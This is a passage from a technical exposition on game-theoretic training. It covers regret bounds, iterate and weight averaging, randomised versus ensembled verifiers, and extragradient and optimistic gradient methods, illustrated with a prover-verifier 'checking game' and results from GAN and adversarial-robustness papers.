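The average can converge faster if both players use optimistic updates, which treat the previous gradient as a forecast of the next one. In the plain regret bound, a player pays for the squared length of every gradient. An optimistic player pays only for the error in its forecast, which is small when the opponent moves slowly. Nguyen and colleagues state the standard form of such a bound, which dates from 2015:

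Reg(T) ≤ α + β Σ‖u(t) − u(t−1)‖² − γ Σ‖x(t) − x(t−1)‖².

Here u(t) lists the payoff each of the player's actions would earn in round t, and α, β and γ are positive constants. The first sum measures how much those payoffs changed, and the second measures how much the player's strategy changed.

In a matrix game, a player's payoffs change only because the opponent moves. When we add the two players' regret bounds, each player's positive term is therefore at most a constant times the squared movements that appear with a minus sign in the other player's bound. With small enough steps, the negative terms outweigh the positive ones, so the sum of the regrets stays below a constant for the whole run. Dividing by T gives a gap of order 1/T. If either player moves erratically, the other's forecasts become poor and the improvement is lost. Nguyen and colleagues note that no faster dependence on T is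 possible in the worst case for an average that weights all steps equally.

Noise from random batches limits the gain from optimism. Gidel and colleagues give the bound R²/(ηT) + 6.5ησ² for an optimistic method with a fixed step size η. Without noise, the second term disappears and the rate is 1/T. With noise, the step size has to shrink as T grows, which brings the rate back to 1/√T, though with a better constant because σ is usually much smaller than M.

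Alternating updates can also reach 1/T without a forecast, but the proof above has to change. The second player responds to x(t+1), so its gradient steps give it low regret against x(t+1), while the first player's regret is measured at (x(t), y(t)). The sums that cancelled in that proof are now Σ f(x(t), y(t)) and Σ f(x(t+1), y(t)), and their difference leaves an extra term. Nguyen and colleagues point out that this term can have either sign for learning rules in general. For gradient steps in a bilinear game, it never weakens the bound, because a gradient step never worsens a player's outcome while the opponent's strategy stays fixed.

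Nan and colleagues proved in 2025 that the improvement is real when the players have limits. If a matrix game has a fully mixed equilibrium and the fixed step size η is small enough, alternating GDA gives

Gap(x̄, ȳ) ≤ (9 + 4η‖A‖)/(ηT),

where ‖A‖ is the largest singular value of the payoff matrix A. The permitted step size depends on the smallest probability that the equilibrium assigns to any action, so an action that the equilibrium uses rarely forces the players to take small steps. Games without such an equilibrium have the same rate if training starts close enough to an equilibrium.

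Nan and colleagues ran experiments on random games with between 10 × 20 and 60 × 120 actions, using a step size of 0.01 and a million steps. Alternating updates converged at the 1/T rate after a slow start. Simultaneous updates with the same fixed step size failed to converge, which the constant term in the regret bound allows. They also computed worst cases numerically for runs of 5 to 50 steps, choosing the best step size for each length. Simultaneous updates still converged at only a 1/√T rate, so tuning the step size does not seem to make up for the lack of alternation.

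### When the average diverges

The guarantee for gradient steps needs a bounded set so that the distance D and the gradient length G are both finite. In a bilinear game, G grows with the opponent's parameters. Gidel and colleagues showed what happens without bounds in the game f(x, y) = xy.

With simultaneous steps of size h, each step changes x by −h·y(t) and y by h·x(t). Adding up these changes from step 0 to step T gives

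x(T) − x(0) = −hTȳ,  y(T) − y(0) = hTx̄,

where the averages cover the T pairs before the last. The average's distance from equilibrium is therefore the distance between the first and last pairs, divided by hT. The divisor grows in proportion to T, but the last pair's distance from equilibrium grows exponentially, as (1 + h²)^(T/2). The exponential eventually wins, and the average diverges.

The average can be close to equilibrium early in training and still diverge later. If the checking game starts again without limits from x = 0.1 and y = 0, with h = 0.1, the average is 0.006 from equilibrium after 63 steps, or one lap. The distance is 0.012 after 200 steps, 0.145 after 1,000 and about 10.5 after 2,000, when the last iterate is nearly 2,100 away.

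With alternating updates, almost the same sum applies, but the pair stays on its ellipse. The distance between the first and last pairs is therefore bounded, and the average's distance from equilibrium shrinks as 1/t. From the same starting point, that distance is at most about 0.002 after 1,000 steps and 0.001 after 2,000. As long as h is below 2, larger steps make the average converge faster here because the players go around the ellipse more times in the same number of steps.

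A smaller step also makes the average of the simultaneous updates converge. If a run lasts T steps with h = 1/√T, the last pair's distance from equilibrium grows by a factor of (1 + 1/T)^(T/2), which is at most about 1.65. The average is then at most 2.65/√T times the starting distance from equilibrium. For the 1,000-step run this bound is 0.0084, whereas the fixed step of 0.1 gave 0.145. The step size has to be set for the planned length of training, and a run that continues past that length with the same step will eventually diverge.

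The other remedy is to limit the parameters. In the Gaussian example of Daskalakis and colleagues, the generator kept cycling when they clipped the discriminator's weights, but the average over its cycle equalled the true mean. Some learning rules work without limits. *Unconstrained Online Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2023) constructs a low-regret rule for unbounded sets and applies it to convex-concave games. *Dealing with unbounded gradients in stochastic saddle-point optimization* adds penalties on large iterates, which cancel terms in the regret that could otherwise grow uncontrollably. Because the gap can be infinite on unbounded sets, its analysis instead compares the average with a chosen pair (x′, y′), using f(x̄, y′) − f(x′, ȳ).

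### Uniform and exponential averages

A developer can compute an average during training without storing every iterate. After each step, the stored average moves part of the way towards the new iterate:

z̄(T) = (1 − w)z̄(T−1) + w·z(T).

Setting w = 1/T gives the uniform average, which weights every step equally. Setting w to a constant 1 − β gives an exponential moving average, which multiplies an iterate's weight by β at each later step. Most of the weight lies on roughly the last 1/(1 − β) steps, which we call the window.

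The regret proof shows convergence for a uniform average, but not for an exponential average with a fixed β. The proof works for any non-negative weights, provided that we weight the regrets in the same way and divide by the sum of the weights instead of T. Uniform weights add up to T, so the divisor keeps growing. If the newest iterate has weight 1, exponential weights never add up to more than 1/(1 − β), so the divisor stays bounded however long we train.

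The checking game shows the effect directly. Start an alternating run with h = 0.1 from x = 0.4 and a verifier at a fair coin. The players go round in about 63 steps without touching their limits, and the current verifier's worst-case fooled rate rises to 90% twice a lap. With β = 0.9 the window is 10 steps, less than a sixth of a lap. For most of the lap the strategies in the window all lean the same way, so averaging them cancels little. The averaged verifier follows the current one about seven steps behind and swings 73% as far. Once the effect of the starting point has faded, the fraction of the swing that remains in the average is

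(1 − β) / √((1 − β)² + βh²).

| β | Window in steps | Swing that remains | Highest worst-case fooled rate in a lap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No averaging | 1 | 100% | 90% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 73% | 79% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 10% | 54% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1% | 50.4% |

*The Unusual Effectiveness of Averaging in GAN Training* (Yazıcı, Foo and colleagues, 2018) proves that in simple bilinear games the exponential average approaches a cycle around the equilibrium, which shrinks to a point as β approaches 1. But the closer β is to 1, the longer the starting point affects the average. With β = 0.999 and an average that starts at the initial strategies, those strategies still have 37% of the weight after 1,000 steps, which leaves the averaged prover at about x = 0.15. After 1,000 steps of the same run, the uniformly averaged verifier has a worst-case fooled rate of at most 50.8%, and the excess over 50% keeps shrinking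 as 1/T.

Uniform averaging does worse than exponential averaging when early play was poor and later play is good. Suppose a verifier looks only for A during its first 100 steps, then uses a fair coin for the next 900. The uniform average has y = 0.05, for a worst-case fooled rate of 55%, while an exponential average with β = 0.99 gives the bad start almost no weight. Nguyen and colleagues note that, for the same reason, solvers for games such as poker often give later strategies more weight, which can greatly speed up convergence in practice.

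A suitable window length also depends on the step size. Halving the step size in the checking game doubles a lap to about 126 steps, and the 100-step window then removes only about four-fifths of the swing instead of nine-tenths.

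## What the average is when the players are trained models

In the checking game a strategy is a probability, so the mean of two strategies amounts to playing each of them half the time. When the players are neural networks, an iterate is a list of weights, and a network with the mean of two such lists can behave like neither of the originals. A developer who has saved several verifiers during training can combine them in three ways, all of which people call averaging:

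- A mixture of models draws one saved verifier at random for each solution and uses its verdict.
- An ensemble runs every saved verifier on the solution and averages their outputs.
- A weight average is one network in which each weight is the mean of the corresponding weights in the saved verifiers.

The mixture takes no more computation per solution than a single verifier, although the developer has to store every verifier in it. An ensemble of ten verifiers takes ten times as much computation. The weight average needs only the computation and storage of one verifier, which makes it the most attractive of the three in practice, but it has the weakest theoretical support.

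### What the averaging theorem covers

The weight average, the ensemble and the mixture all give the same result if the verifier's acceptance probability is linear in its weights and the objective is linear in that probability. Under the first condition, averaging the weights also averages the acceptance probabilities, so the weight average matches the ensemble. The second condition makes the ensemble match the mixture. The checking game meets both conditions because the verifier's only weight is a probability and the fooled rate is linear in it.

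Outside the linear case, the theorem applies most directly to mixtures. Let X be the mixture that draws one of x(1), …, x(T) with equal probability, and Y the same for the other player. Against a fixed opponent y′, the expected payoff of X is by definition the mean of the payoffs f(x(t), y′). The proof for averaged parameters needed convexity at this step, but here nothing is left to prove, and

Gap(X, Y) = (Reg_x(T) + Reg_y(T)) / T

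holds for any f. In the earlier example with f = (x² − 1)², the minimiser's mixture has zero loss, even though its averaged parameters do not. Non-convexity still causes trouble elsewhere. Gradient steps on a neural network come with no general proof of low regret, so the right-hand side may not be small.

The ensemble has the same guarantee if the objective is convex in the minimiser's outputs and concave in the maximiser's. The weight average has it only if the objective is convex in the minimiser's weights and concave in the maximiser's, which is not the case for neural networks. Cai and colleagues therefore write that averaging the iterates is not possible in nonconvex applications. A developer can still compute the mean of the weights, but the theorem does not guarantee that the resulting network approximates an equilibrium.

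A mixture also differs from the random iterate of the first section in when the draw happens. The random-iterate measure lets the prover respond to the verifier drawn. Against a mixture, the prover must write its solution before the draw, although it may have access to every saved verifier and its probability.

### Two saved verifiers

Suppose a training run produces two verifiers. The A-blind verifier accepts a solution containing flaw A with probability 0.9 and one containing flaw B with probability 0.1. For the B-blind verifier, these two probabilities are swapped. Both accept a correct solution with probability 0.9. Each verifier alone has a worst-case fooled rate of 90%, because a prover can tailor the flaw to the verifier it faces.

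Drawing one of them at random gives flaw A an acceptance probability of (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5, and flaw B the same. This is the equilibrium rate of the checking game. A prover that could see the draw before picking a flaw would again have it accepted 90% of the time.

Averaging the two scores also gives 0.5 for either flaw. If the developer then accepts the solution with that probability, the ensemble behaves like the mixture. But most developers would accept only when the score exceeds a cut-off, such as 0.5. The mean here is exactly 0.5, so a small change in either verifier's score can change the decision. If the A-blind verifier accepted flaw A with probability 0.92, the mean would be 0.51 and the ensemble would accept every solution with that flaw. At 0.88, the mean would be 0.49 and the ensemble would reject them all.

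To average the weights we have to look inside the networks. Let each verifier have two hidden units, and let A and B equal 1 when the solution contains that flaw and 0 otherwise. A hidden unit outputs h = max(0, aA + bB), where a and b are its input weights. The verifier accepts with probability

σ(ln 9 − u₁h₁ − u₂h₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

and u₁ and u₂ are output weights. If neither unit responds, the probability is σ(ln 9) = 0.9. The A-blind verifier uses unit 1 to detect flaw B, with input weight 1 and output weight 2 ln 9, and all the weights of its unit 2 are zero. Flaw B therefore lowers its acceptance probability to σ(−ln 9) = 0.1. The B-blind verifier detects flaw A in the same way with unit 2, and its unit 1 is idle.

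Averaging halves both the input weight and the output weight of each detector, so the signal that reaches the output is a quarter as strong. The averaged network therefore detects both kinds of flaw badly, accepting either with probability σ(ln 9 − ½ ln 9) = σ(ln 3) = 0.75, even though each parent detects one kind well.

| Rule | Accepts flaw A | Accepts flaw B | Accepts a correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|
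| A-blind verifier | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| B-blind verifier | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Random draw | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Averaged scores, used as a probability | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Averaged scores, cut-off at 0.5 | 0 or 1, depending on how ties count | 0 or 1, depending on how ties count | 1 |
| Averaged weights | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.9 |

The same two hidden units could hold both detectors at full strength, and that network would accept either flaw only 10% of the time, but averaging does not produce it.

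The result of averaging weights also depends on which unit contains each network's detector. For example, two copies of the A-blind verifier behave identically if one has its flaw-B detector in unit 1 and the other has it in unit 2. Both accept flaw B with probability 0.1, but the network with their averaged weights accepts it with probability 0.5.

### Losses, cut-offs and repeated draws

Averaging the verifiers' acceptance probabilities gives the same loss as the mixture only when the loss is linear in that probability. The fooled rate is linear, but the log loss commonly used to train classifiers is not. For a flawed solution, log loss equals −ln(1 − p), where p is the acceptance probability. On flaw A, the two verifiers have log losses of 2.30 and 0.11, so the mixture's mean loss is 1.20, while the ensemble's averaged probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69. The ensemble therefore has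 a much lower log loss than the mixture, although a prover fools both equally often. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (2017) likewise notes that a mixture of generators enters the GAN objective linearly, but a mixture of discriminators need not.

The developer must also draw from the mixture again for each solution. If a prover submits two solutions with flaw A, the probability that both are accepted is 0.25 with separate draws and (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41 with a single draw for both.

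A cut-off turns every acceptance probability into 0 or 1. The prover never succeeds if all flawed solutions score below the cut-off, but if it can find one that scores above, it will succeed every time with that solution, even though the mixture might have accepted it only 51% of the time.

An ensemble with a cut-off can be worse than both of its members. Suppose the lower score in the example is 0.2 instead of 0.1, so that flaw A scores 0.9 and 0.2 and flaw B scores 0.2 and 0.9. With a cut-off of 0.5, each verifier alone accepts only one kind of flaw, but the mean score is 0.55 for both kinds, so the ensemble accepts both. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) proved in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* that picking a member at random never gives a higher error under attack than the worst member does. They also showed that averaging scores before the final decision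 does not have this guarantee.

A better cut-off can reverse the comparison. In the original example, any cut-off between 0.5 and 0.9 rejects both kinds of flaw and accepts every correct solution. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) proves that for any mixture of two-class classifiers, some weighted ensemble with a cut-off does at least as well under attack.

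Suppose the developer of a verifier draws a cut-off uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and accepts a solution if its averaged score is higher. Each solution then passes with probability equal to its score, as it does under the mixture. The prover's best flawed solution is the one with the highest score, whatever the cut-off. The mixture's error is therefore the mean of the errors at all the fixed cut-offs, so at least one fixed cut-off does no worse than the mixture. To find it, the developer has to know how high flawed solutions can score under the strongest attack, which is as hard as measuring the worst-case fooled rate.

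### Equilibria that a single deterministic model cannot hold

The ensemble in the example wins by running both verifiers on every solution, which takes two checks when the checking game allows only one. A deterministic verifier limited to one check always makes the same choice for the same text, so a prover that knows the verifier can fool it every time. Averaging the weights of several such verifiers does not help, because it produces another deterministic verifier. A network can represent the equilibrium only if it outputs a probability and something else makes the random choice.

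Image classifiers face a similar problem when an attacker can alter each image slightly. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) proved, for its version of this game, that no equilibrium exists between a deterministic classifier and an attacker, and that a mixture of classifiers can beat any deterministic one. Other researchers have proved that an optimal deterministic classifier exists. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues attribute much of the conflict to which classifiers are allowed. The results favouring deterministic classifiers allow practically any rule, whereas a developer has to choose from a limited family, such as networks of a given architecture.

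They give an example with four data points, where the family consists of all linear classifiers. No linear classifier has an error under attack below 1/3, and two different ones reach that value. An even mixture of the two has an error of 1/4. Their general formula is

error of the mixture = mean error of its members − expected matching-penny gap.

The gap at a data point is the share of the mixture that an attacker could fool by tailoring an alteration to each classifier, minus the largest share it could fool with a single alteration. In the example, one point that makes up a sixth of the data has a gap of 1/2, because an attacker can fool each classifier there but can't fool both with the same alteration. Multiplying that gap by the point's share of the data gives the whole improvement of 1/12.

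Dbouk and Shanbhag found the exact condition under which mixing two classifiers helps. Let e₁ and e₂ be the classifiers' errors under attack, and let P be the share of inputs on which an attacker can fool either one but never both at once. If P exceeds the difference between e₁ and e₂, choosing each classifier with probability 1/2 is optimal and gives an error of (e₁ + e₂ − P)/2. Otherwise, it is best to use the better classifier alone. Two verifiers that each look for one kind of flaw have e₁ = e₂ = P = 1, so the optimal mixture has an error of 1/2. The practical defence in *Randomization matters* used its two classifiers with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. By this theorem, that split can never be uniquely best, and stronger attacks later broke the defence.

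The gains in real networks have been modest because an alteration that fools one network often fools the others. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images, Dbouk and Shanbhag measured 48.7% accuracy under attack for one adversarially trained network. Accuracy was 51.4% with a random draw from four independently trained networks, and 52.1% when they trained the four specifically for random drawing. A comparable ensemble that ran four networks on every image had almost the same accuracy but needed four times the computation. Under their theoretical limit, a random draw from four networks with accuracies near 49% could have reached as much as 87%.

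The argument about cut-offs applies to an accept-or-reject verifier because it has only two possible outputs, but the argument can fail when there are more. In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) constructed data with more than two classes for which randomising significantly lowers the best achievable error. A verifier that chooses among several grades could therefore have a higher error without randomisation, whatever cut-offs it uses.

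Two constructions turn a random rule into a fixed model, but the result is larger or takes more computation to run. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* combines a mixture of generators into one network. The random input passes through every generator, and a selector uses the same randomness to pick one and switch off the rest. If each generator has p parameters, the combined network needs on the order of p², ignoring other factors. A verifier could work this way only if it received random numbers along with each solution. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) removes the randomness from classifiers that add noise to their input. It draws many noise samples in advance and takes a majority vote over the resulting copies of the classifier. With enough copies, the vote's error under attack stays closely related to that of the random classifier. Like an ensemble,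 the vote runs the model once per copy.

### Experiments with mixtures and averaged weights

Researchers tested both approaches on GANs in 2017 and 2018, mostly scoring the generated images with two metrics. The inception score uses a pretrained classifier to measure how recognisable and varied the images are, and higher is better. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better.

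The 2017 GAN paper trained a mixture of five generators and five discriminators, each with its own weights, and also learned the probability of drawing each network. The objective averaged over all 25 pairings and included a term that kept the probabilities from collapsing onto a few networks. On CIFAR-10, the mixture had an inception score of 7.72, compared with 7.34 for a single GAN of five times the usual size, which suggests that the benefit did not come from size alone. With a Wasserstein objective, the scores were 4.04 for the mixture and 3.82 for a single GAN. Because the networks were trained together as a mixture, the experiment does not show what would happen if a developer drew from the saved checkpoints of an ordinary run.

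Gidel and colleagues averaged the weights of GANs trained on CIFAR-10 for 500,000 generator updates. They used five variants of Adam, a widely used gradient method, and repeated each run with five random seeds. With a residual network and a gradient penalty, uniform averaging raised the inception score for all five variants but worsened the FID for three. Exponential averaging with β = 0.9999 improved both scores for all five. With simultaneous updates, for example, the FID was 23.7 without averaging, 26.3 with a uniform average and 21.9 with an exponential one, although results varied by several points between seeds. They observed that uniform averaging made images blurrier, and suggested that FID penalises blur more heavily than the inception score does.

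Yazıcı and colleagues ran a larger comparison with alternating updates. They averaged only the generator and left the training unchanged. They started the uniform average after 100,000 steps. The table shows the FID for one architecture on three datasets, and each value is the mean of three runs.

| Dataset | No averaging | Exponential average (β = 0.9999) | Uniform average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.8 | 12.6 | 16.6 |
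| STL-10 | 22.3 | 19.6 | 26.1 |
| ImageNet | 24.6 | 21.8 | 26.8 |

Longer exponential windows worked better. In a separate set of CIFAR-10 runs, the FID fell steadily from 17.8 at β = 0.9 to 12.9 at β = 0.9999. A uniform average that began at the first step failed, although this is the average that the convex-concave guarantee covers. Yazıcı and colleagues suspected that the generator's weights moved between regions during training, and that averaging across regions produced poor networks. They also found that most of the STL-10 and ImageNet images remained unrecognisable even with averaging, so a better score did not mean the generator had found a good solution.

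These results support exponential weight averaging for getting better images from small GANs. They are much weaker evidence about equilibrium, because image scores do not measure the duality gap. Neither paper scored an averaged discriminator, the player that corresponds to a verifier.

### Checkpoints that lie close together

Weight averaging can work without a guarantee because almost any smooth function is close to linear over a short enough distance. In the two-verifier example, a detector with input weight a and output weight u produces a signal of strength au. If two checkpoints differ by Δa and Δu, the mean of their signals differs from the averaged network's signal by ΔaΔu/4. The two verifiers were so far apart that the averaged network's signal was only half the mean of theirs. If their weights had been ten times closer, the difference would have been a hundred times smaller. For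 smooth networks, the difference between the weight average and the ensemble shrinks with the square of the distance between checkpoints.

Current language-model training uses weight averaging. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a released base model whose weights are an average of the last six pre-training checkpoints, weighted toward the latest. The checkpoints were only 25 optimiser steps apart, yet the merged model consistently beat each of them. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) averaged windows of 12 to 16 checkpoints from a single run and its continuations, but found only small improvements in German and did not treat merging as a decisive source of capability.

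*A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) explains that checkpoints from one training trajectory can usually be interpolated with little loss, but models that started from different initial weights first need their neurons matched up. This is because such models can have the same detector in different units, as the two copies of the A-blind verifier do.

The models in both pre-training reports minimise a loss with no opponent. Their late checkpoints differ mainly by noise around one good region, and averaging removes that noise. In adversarial training, checkpoints also differ because the opponent has changed. In the checking game, the verifiers whose errors cancel best are half a lap apart, where they also differ most. A short averaging window keeps the weights close together but leaves most of the swing, while a window that covers whole laps may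 combine networks that are too far apart to average. Long exponential windows worked in the GAN experiments, which suggests that a workable compromise existed there, but the same window length may not work for another model.

A developer can test for this problem by running the weight average and the ensemble on the same solutions. If their acceptance probabilities agree, the weight average can stand in for the ensemble on those solutions. Some of the solutions should come from a prover trained against the weight average, since ordinary solutions may not reveal where the two differ. *Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging* (2026) describes an established procedure that adds a checkpoint to the average only if accuracy on held-out data improves. For a verifier, the held-out data would need new attacks after each addition, because each one changes the verifier the prover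 is attacking.

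## Extragradient and optimistic updates

Averaging cancels the rotation only after training, and for neural networks it yields either a mixture of models or an averaged network with no convergence guarantee. A different update rule can remove the rotation during training, so that the final pair of models approaches equilibrium. The two best-known such rules are extragradient, which computes a second gradient at every step, and the optimistic update, which reuses a previous gradient. Both approximate the implicit step, which is easy to analyse but usually requires too much computation to be practical.

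### The implicit step

A plain step uses the gradient at the pair that the players are leaving. An implicit step uses the gradient at the pair they are about to reach:

z(t+1) = z(t) − ηF(z(t+1)).

On f = xy with step size h, this means x⁺ = x − hy⁺ and y⁺ = y + hx⁺. Solving for the old values and squaring gives

x² + y² = (x⁺ + hy⁺)² + (y⁺ − hx⁺)² = (1 + h²)((x⁺)² + (y⁺)²).

The squared distance from equilibrium therefore shrinks by a factor of 1 + h², and Gidel and colleagues point out that this holds for every step size. An implicit step is a plain step run backwards. It lies along the tangent at the new pair to the circle around the equilibrium, so the old pair must lie outside that circle.

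The same argument covers any convex-concave game without limits. The joint gradient F is zero at an equilibrium z*, and expanding the square gives

‖z(t) − z*‖² = ‖z(t+1) − z*‖² + 2η⟨F(z(t+1)), z(t+1) − z*⟩ + η²‖F(z(t+1))‖².

Monotonicity makes the middle term non-negative, so the distance falls at every step until the gradient is zero.

The difficulty is that z(t+1) appears on both sides of the rule. Finding it amounts to solving another min-max problem,

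min over x, max over y of f(x, y) + ‖x − x(t)‖²/(2η) − ‖y − y(t)‖²/(2η),

in which each player pays a penalty for moving away from its current position. This is the proximal point method, which Martinet introduced in 1970 and Rockafellar studied in 1976. The penalties make the inner problem strongly monotone, so small plain steps can solve it, but every outer step then contains a training run of its own. Larger steps contract faster only because they weaken the penalties, which makes the inner problem more like the original one.

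Mokhtari, Ozdaglar and Pattathil (2019), in *A Unified Analysis of Extra-gradient and Optimistic Gradient Methods*, showed that extragradient and optimistic steps both approximate the implicit step with an error that shrinks faster than η². The result holds for smooth objectives, including non-convex ones. A plain gradient step also approximates the implicit step, but its error is of order η², which is large enough to cause divergence on the objective xy. There, the implicit step divides the squared distance to equilibrium by 1 + η², while the plain step multiplies it by the same factor.

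### Extragradient

Korpelevich published the extragradient method in 1976. One step has three parts:

1. From the current pair z, take a trial step to z̃ = z − ηF(z).
2. Measure the gradient at the trial pair, F(z̃).
3. Go back to z and step to z⁺ = z − ηF(z̃).

If the strategies are constrained, the players move to the nearest permitted pair after both the trial step and the final step. Gidel and colleagues note that Korpelevich traced the idea to work by Polyak in 1963, in which extrapolated "prices" gave stability.

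On xy the trial pair is (x − hy, y + hx), so the full step gives

x⁺ = x − h(y + hx) = x − hy − h²x,
y⁺ = y + h(x − hy) = y + hx − h²y.

This is a plain step plus a pull of h² times the current distance, directed at the equilibrium. Squaring and adding, with the cross terms cancelling as before, multiplies the squared distance by

(1 − h²)² + h² = 1 − h² + h⁴.

The factor is below 1 for every h below 1. It is smallest at h = 1/√2, where each step reduces the squared distance by a quarter.

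The pull arises because each player responds to a move its opponent has not yet made. In the checking game with η = 0.05 (so h = 0.1), if the prover is at x = 0.1 and the verifier tosses a fair coin, a plain step leaves the prover at 0.1, because flaws A and B are equally likely to get past the verifier. The trial step moves the verifier to y = 0.01, leaning towards A. The prover's gradient at the trial pair reflects that lean, so the prover moves to x = 0.099 in the same step that moves the verifier to 0.01.

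After 1,000 such steps, the pair is about 0.0007 from equilibrium, and the final verifier is fooled at most 50.07% of the time, even in the worst case. Plain simultaneous steps from the same start had reached the limits by step 329, and alternating steps were still circling about 0.1 from equilibrium.

The contraction does not depend on the game being bilinear. Suppose that F is L-Lipschitz, meaning that ‖F(z) − F(w)‖ ≤ L‖z − w‖ for any two pairs, and that the players have no limits. The new squared distance is

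‖z⁺ − z*‖² = ‖z − z*‖² − 2η⟨F(z̃), z − z*⟩ + η²‖F(z̃)‖².

Since z = z̃ + ηF(z), we can replace z − z* by (z̃ − z*) + ηF(z). Monotonicity makes the inner product of F(z̃) with z̃ − z* non-negative, which leaves

‖z⁺ − z*‖² ≤ ‖z − z*‖² − η²‖F(z)‖² + η²‖F(z̃) − F(z)‖².

The trial step has length η‖F(z)‖, so the last term is at most η⁴L²‖F(z)‖². The distance therefore falls at every step if ηL < 1 and the gradient is not zero. On xy, L = 1 and every inequality here holds with equality, which gives 1 − h² + h⁴ again.

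Limits on the strategies do not prevent convergence in the checking game. If the prover starts by always planting A and the verifier by always looking for A, the prover moves away from A by 0.05 a step while the limit holds the verifier in place. After ten steps, the prover plants A with probability 0.5, and the pair of strategies is 0.5 from equilibrium. The players then spiral inward without touching a limit again, and after another 1,000 steps they are within 0.0035 of equilibrium.

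### The optimistic update

Extragradient spends one of its two gradients on a pair that it then abandons. The optimistic method (OGDA) avoids this expense by forecasting the next gradient from the last two. If the gradient keeps changing by the same amount, the next one will be F(z(t)) + [F(z(t)) − F(z(t−1))]. Putting this forecast into the implicit step gives

z(t+1) = z(t) − 2ηF(z(t)) + ηF(z(t−1)).

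In an optimistic update, each player computes its current gradient, takes a step using both that gradient and the stored previous one, and then overwrites the stored gradient with the current one. The first step has no previous gradient, so the players can use the current one in its place, which makes that step a plain gradient step.

Popov proposed the method for min-max problems in 1980. In 2013, Rakhlin and Sridharan developed a general version for online learning that can use any prediction of the next gradient. Daskalakis and colleagues applied it to GANs in 2017. Gidel and colleagues derived the same rule from extragradient and named it "extrapolation from the past".

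Complex numbers make the contraction factor on xy easy to find. Write the pair as w = x + iy. Multiplying by i turns a point through a right angle, which is the direction in which the players move, so an optimistic step is

w(t+1) = w(t) + 2ih·w(t) − ih·w(t−1).

Trying w(t) = rᵗ gives the equation r² − (1 + 2ih)r + ih = 0, whose solutions are

r = (1 + 2ih ± √(1 − 4h²))/2.

For h below 1/2, the squared lengths of these two numbers are (1 ± √(1 − 4h²))/2. Every run is a combination of the two solutions. The smaller one dies out almost at once, so in the long run each step multiplies the squared distance by

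(1 + √(1 − 4h²))/2.

For small h this is about 1 − h² − h⁴, which agrees with extragradient up to the h² term. At h = 0.1 the factor is 0.9899, compared with 0.9901 for extragradient and 1.01 for plain simultaneous steps. Starting from x = 0.1, the checking game is about 0.0006 from equilibrium after 1,000 optimistic steps.

The method's factor falls to 1/2 as h approaches 1/2, then rises quickly. The players diverge once h exceeds 1/√3 (about 0.577), while extragradient converges up to h = 1.

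The forecast need not have exactly the standard weight. Mokhtari and colleagues studied the rule

z(t+1) = z(t) − αF(z(t)) − β[F(z(t)) − F(z(t−1))],

which is the standard method when α = β. They proved convergence in bilinear games with an invertible payoff matrix when β is slightly smaller than α. The game xy allows more room. The squared distance there changes by a factor of about 1 + α² − 2αβ for small steps, so the players converge as long as β is more than half of α.

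With limits on the strategies, Popov's version keeps two sequences. If P moves a pair to the nearest permitted one, each step computes

z′(t) = P[z(t) − ηF(z′(t−1))],
z(t+1) = P[z(t) − ηF(z′(t))].

The first line is extragradient's trial step with a stored gradient in place of a new one. Without constraints on the players, substituting one line into the other shows that the trial pairs z′ follow exactly the optimistic rule above. Several other one-gradient methods coincide with it in that case. *Linear Last-iterate Convergence in Constrained Saddle-point Optimization* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2020) explains that the methods differ when the players have constraints, because they project at different moments. A convergence proof for one version therefore does not automatically cover another.

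### From a neighbourhood to the exact equilibrium

The theorem that drew machine-learning researchers to the optimistic method was weaker than the calculation on xy suggests. Daskalakis and colleagues considered min over x, max over y of xᵀAy, without limits on x or y and with A scaled so that its largest singular value is at most 1. They assumed that x(0) lies in the column space of A and y(0) in that of Aᵀ. They also set the fictitious pair before the start to twice the starting pair, so that the first step leaves the players where they are. Let γ be one over the square of A's smallest non-zero singular value, and measure the squared distance from equilibrium by

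Δ(t) = ‖Aᵀx(t)‖² + ‖Ay(t)‖².

For a small enough constant step size, below 1/(3γ²), they proved that from the third step on

Δ(t) ≤ (1 − η²/γ²)Δ(t−1) + 16η³Δ(0).

The first term contracts, but the second adds the same amount at every step. The bound therefore levels off at 16ηγ²Δ(0), and the theorem guarantees only that the last iterate ends up within a distance proportional to √η of equilibrium.

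On xy, where γ = 1, a step size of 0.1 gives a limiting bound of 1.6 times the initial squared distance, so the guaranteed neighbourhood contains the starting point. To guarantee that the method eventually gets within a tenth of the initial distance, the step size must be below 0.000625, and the contracting term then takes about 2.6 million steps to fall by a factor of e. With a step size of 0.1, the method actually reaches a tenth of the initial distance in about 455 steps. The neighbourhood is an artefact of the proof, which bounds an error term that actually shrinks along with the distance.

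Liang and Stokes (2018) proved in *Interaction Matters* that the last iterate converges exponentially fast to the equilibrium, not just to a neighbourhood of it, in games with a square, invertible payoff matrix. The step size does not depend on how close to the equilibrium the iterate must get. By their reading, the 2017 theorem required a step size of order ε² and about ε⁻⁴ log(1/ε) steps to reach a distance ε. For the game xy, their theorem uses a step size h ≈ 0.35 and guarantees that the distance to the equilibrium falls to a tenth of its initial value within 65 steps.

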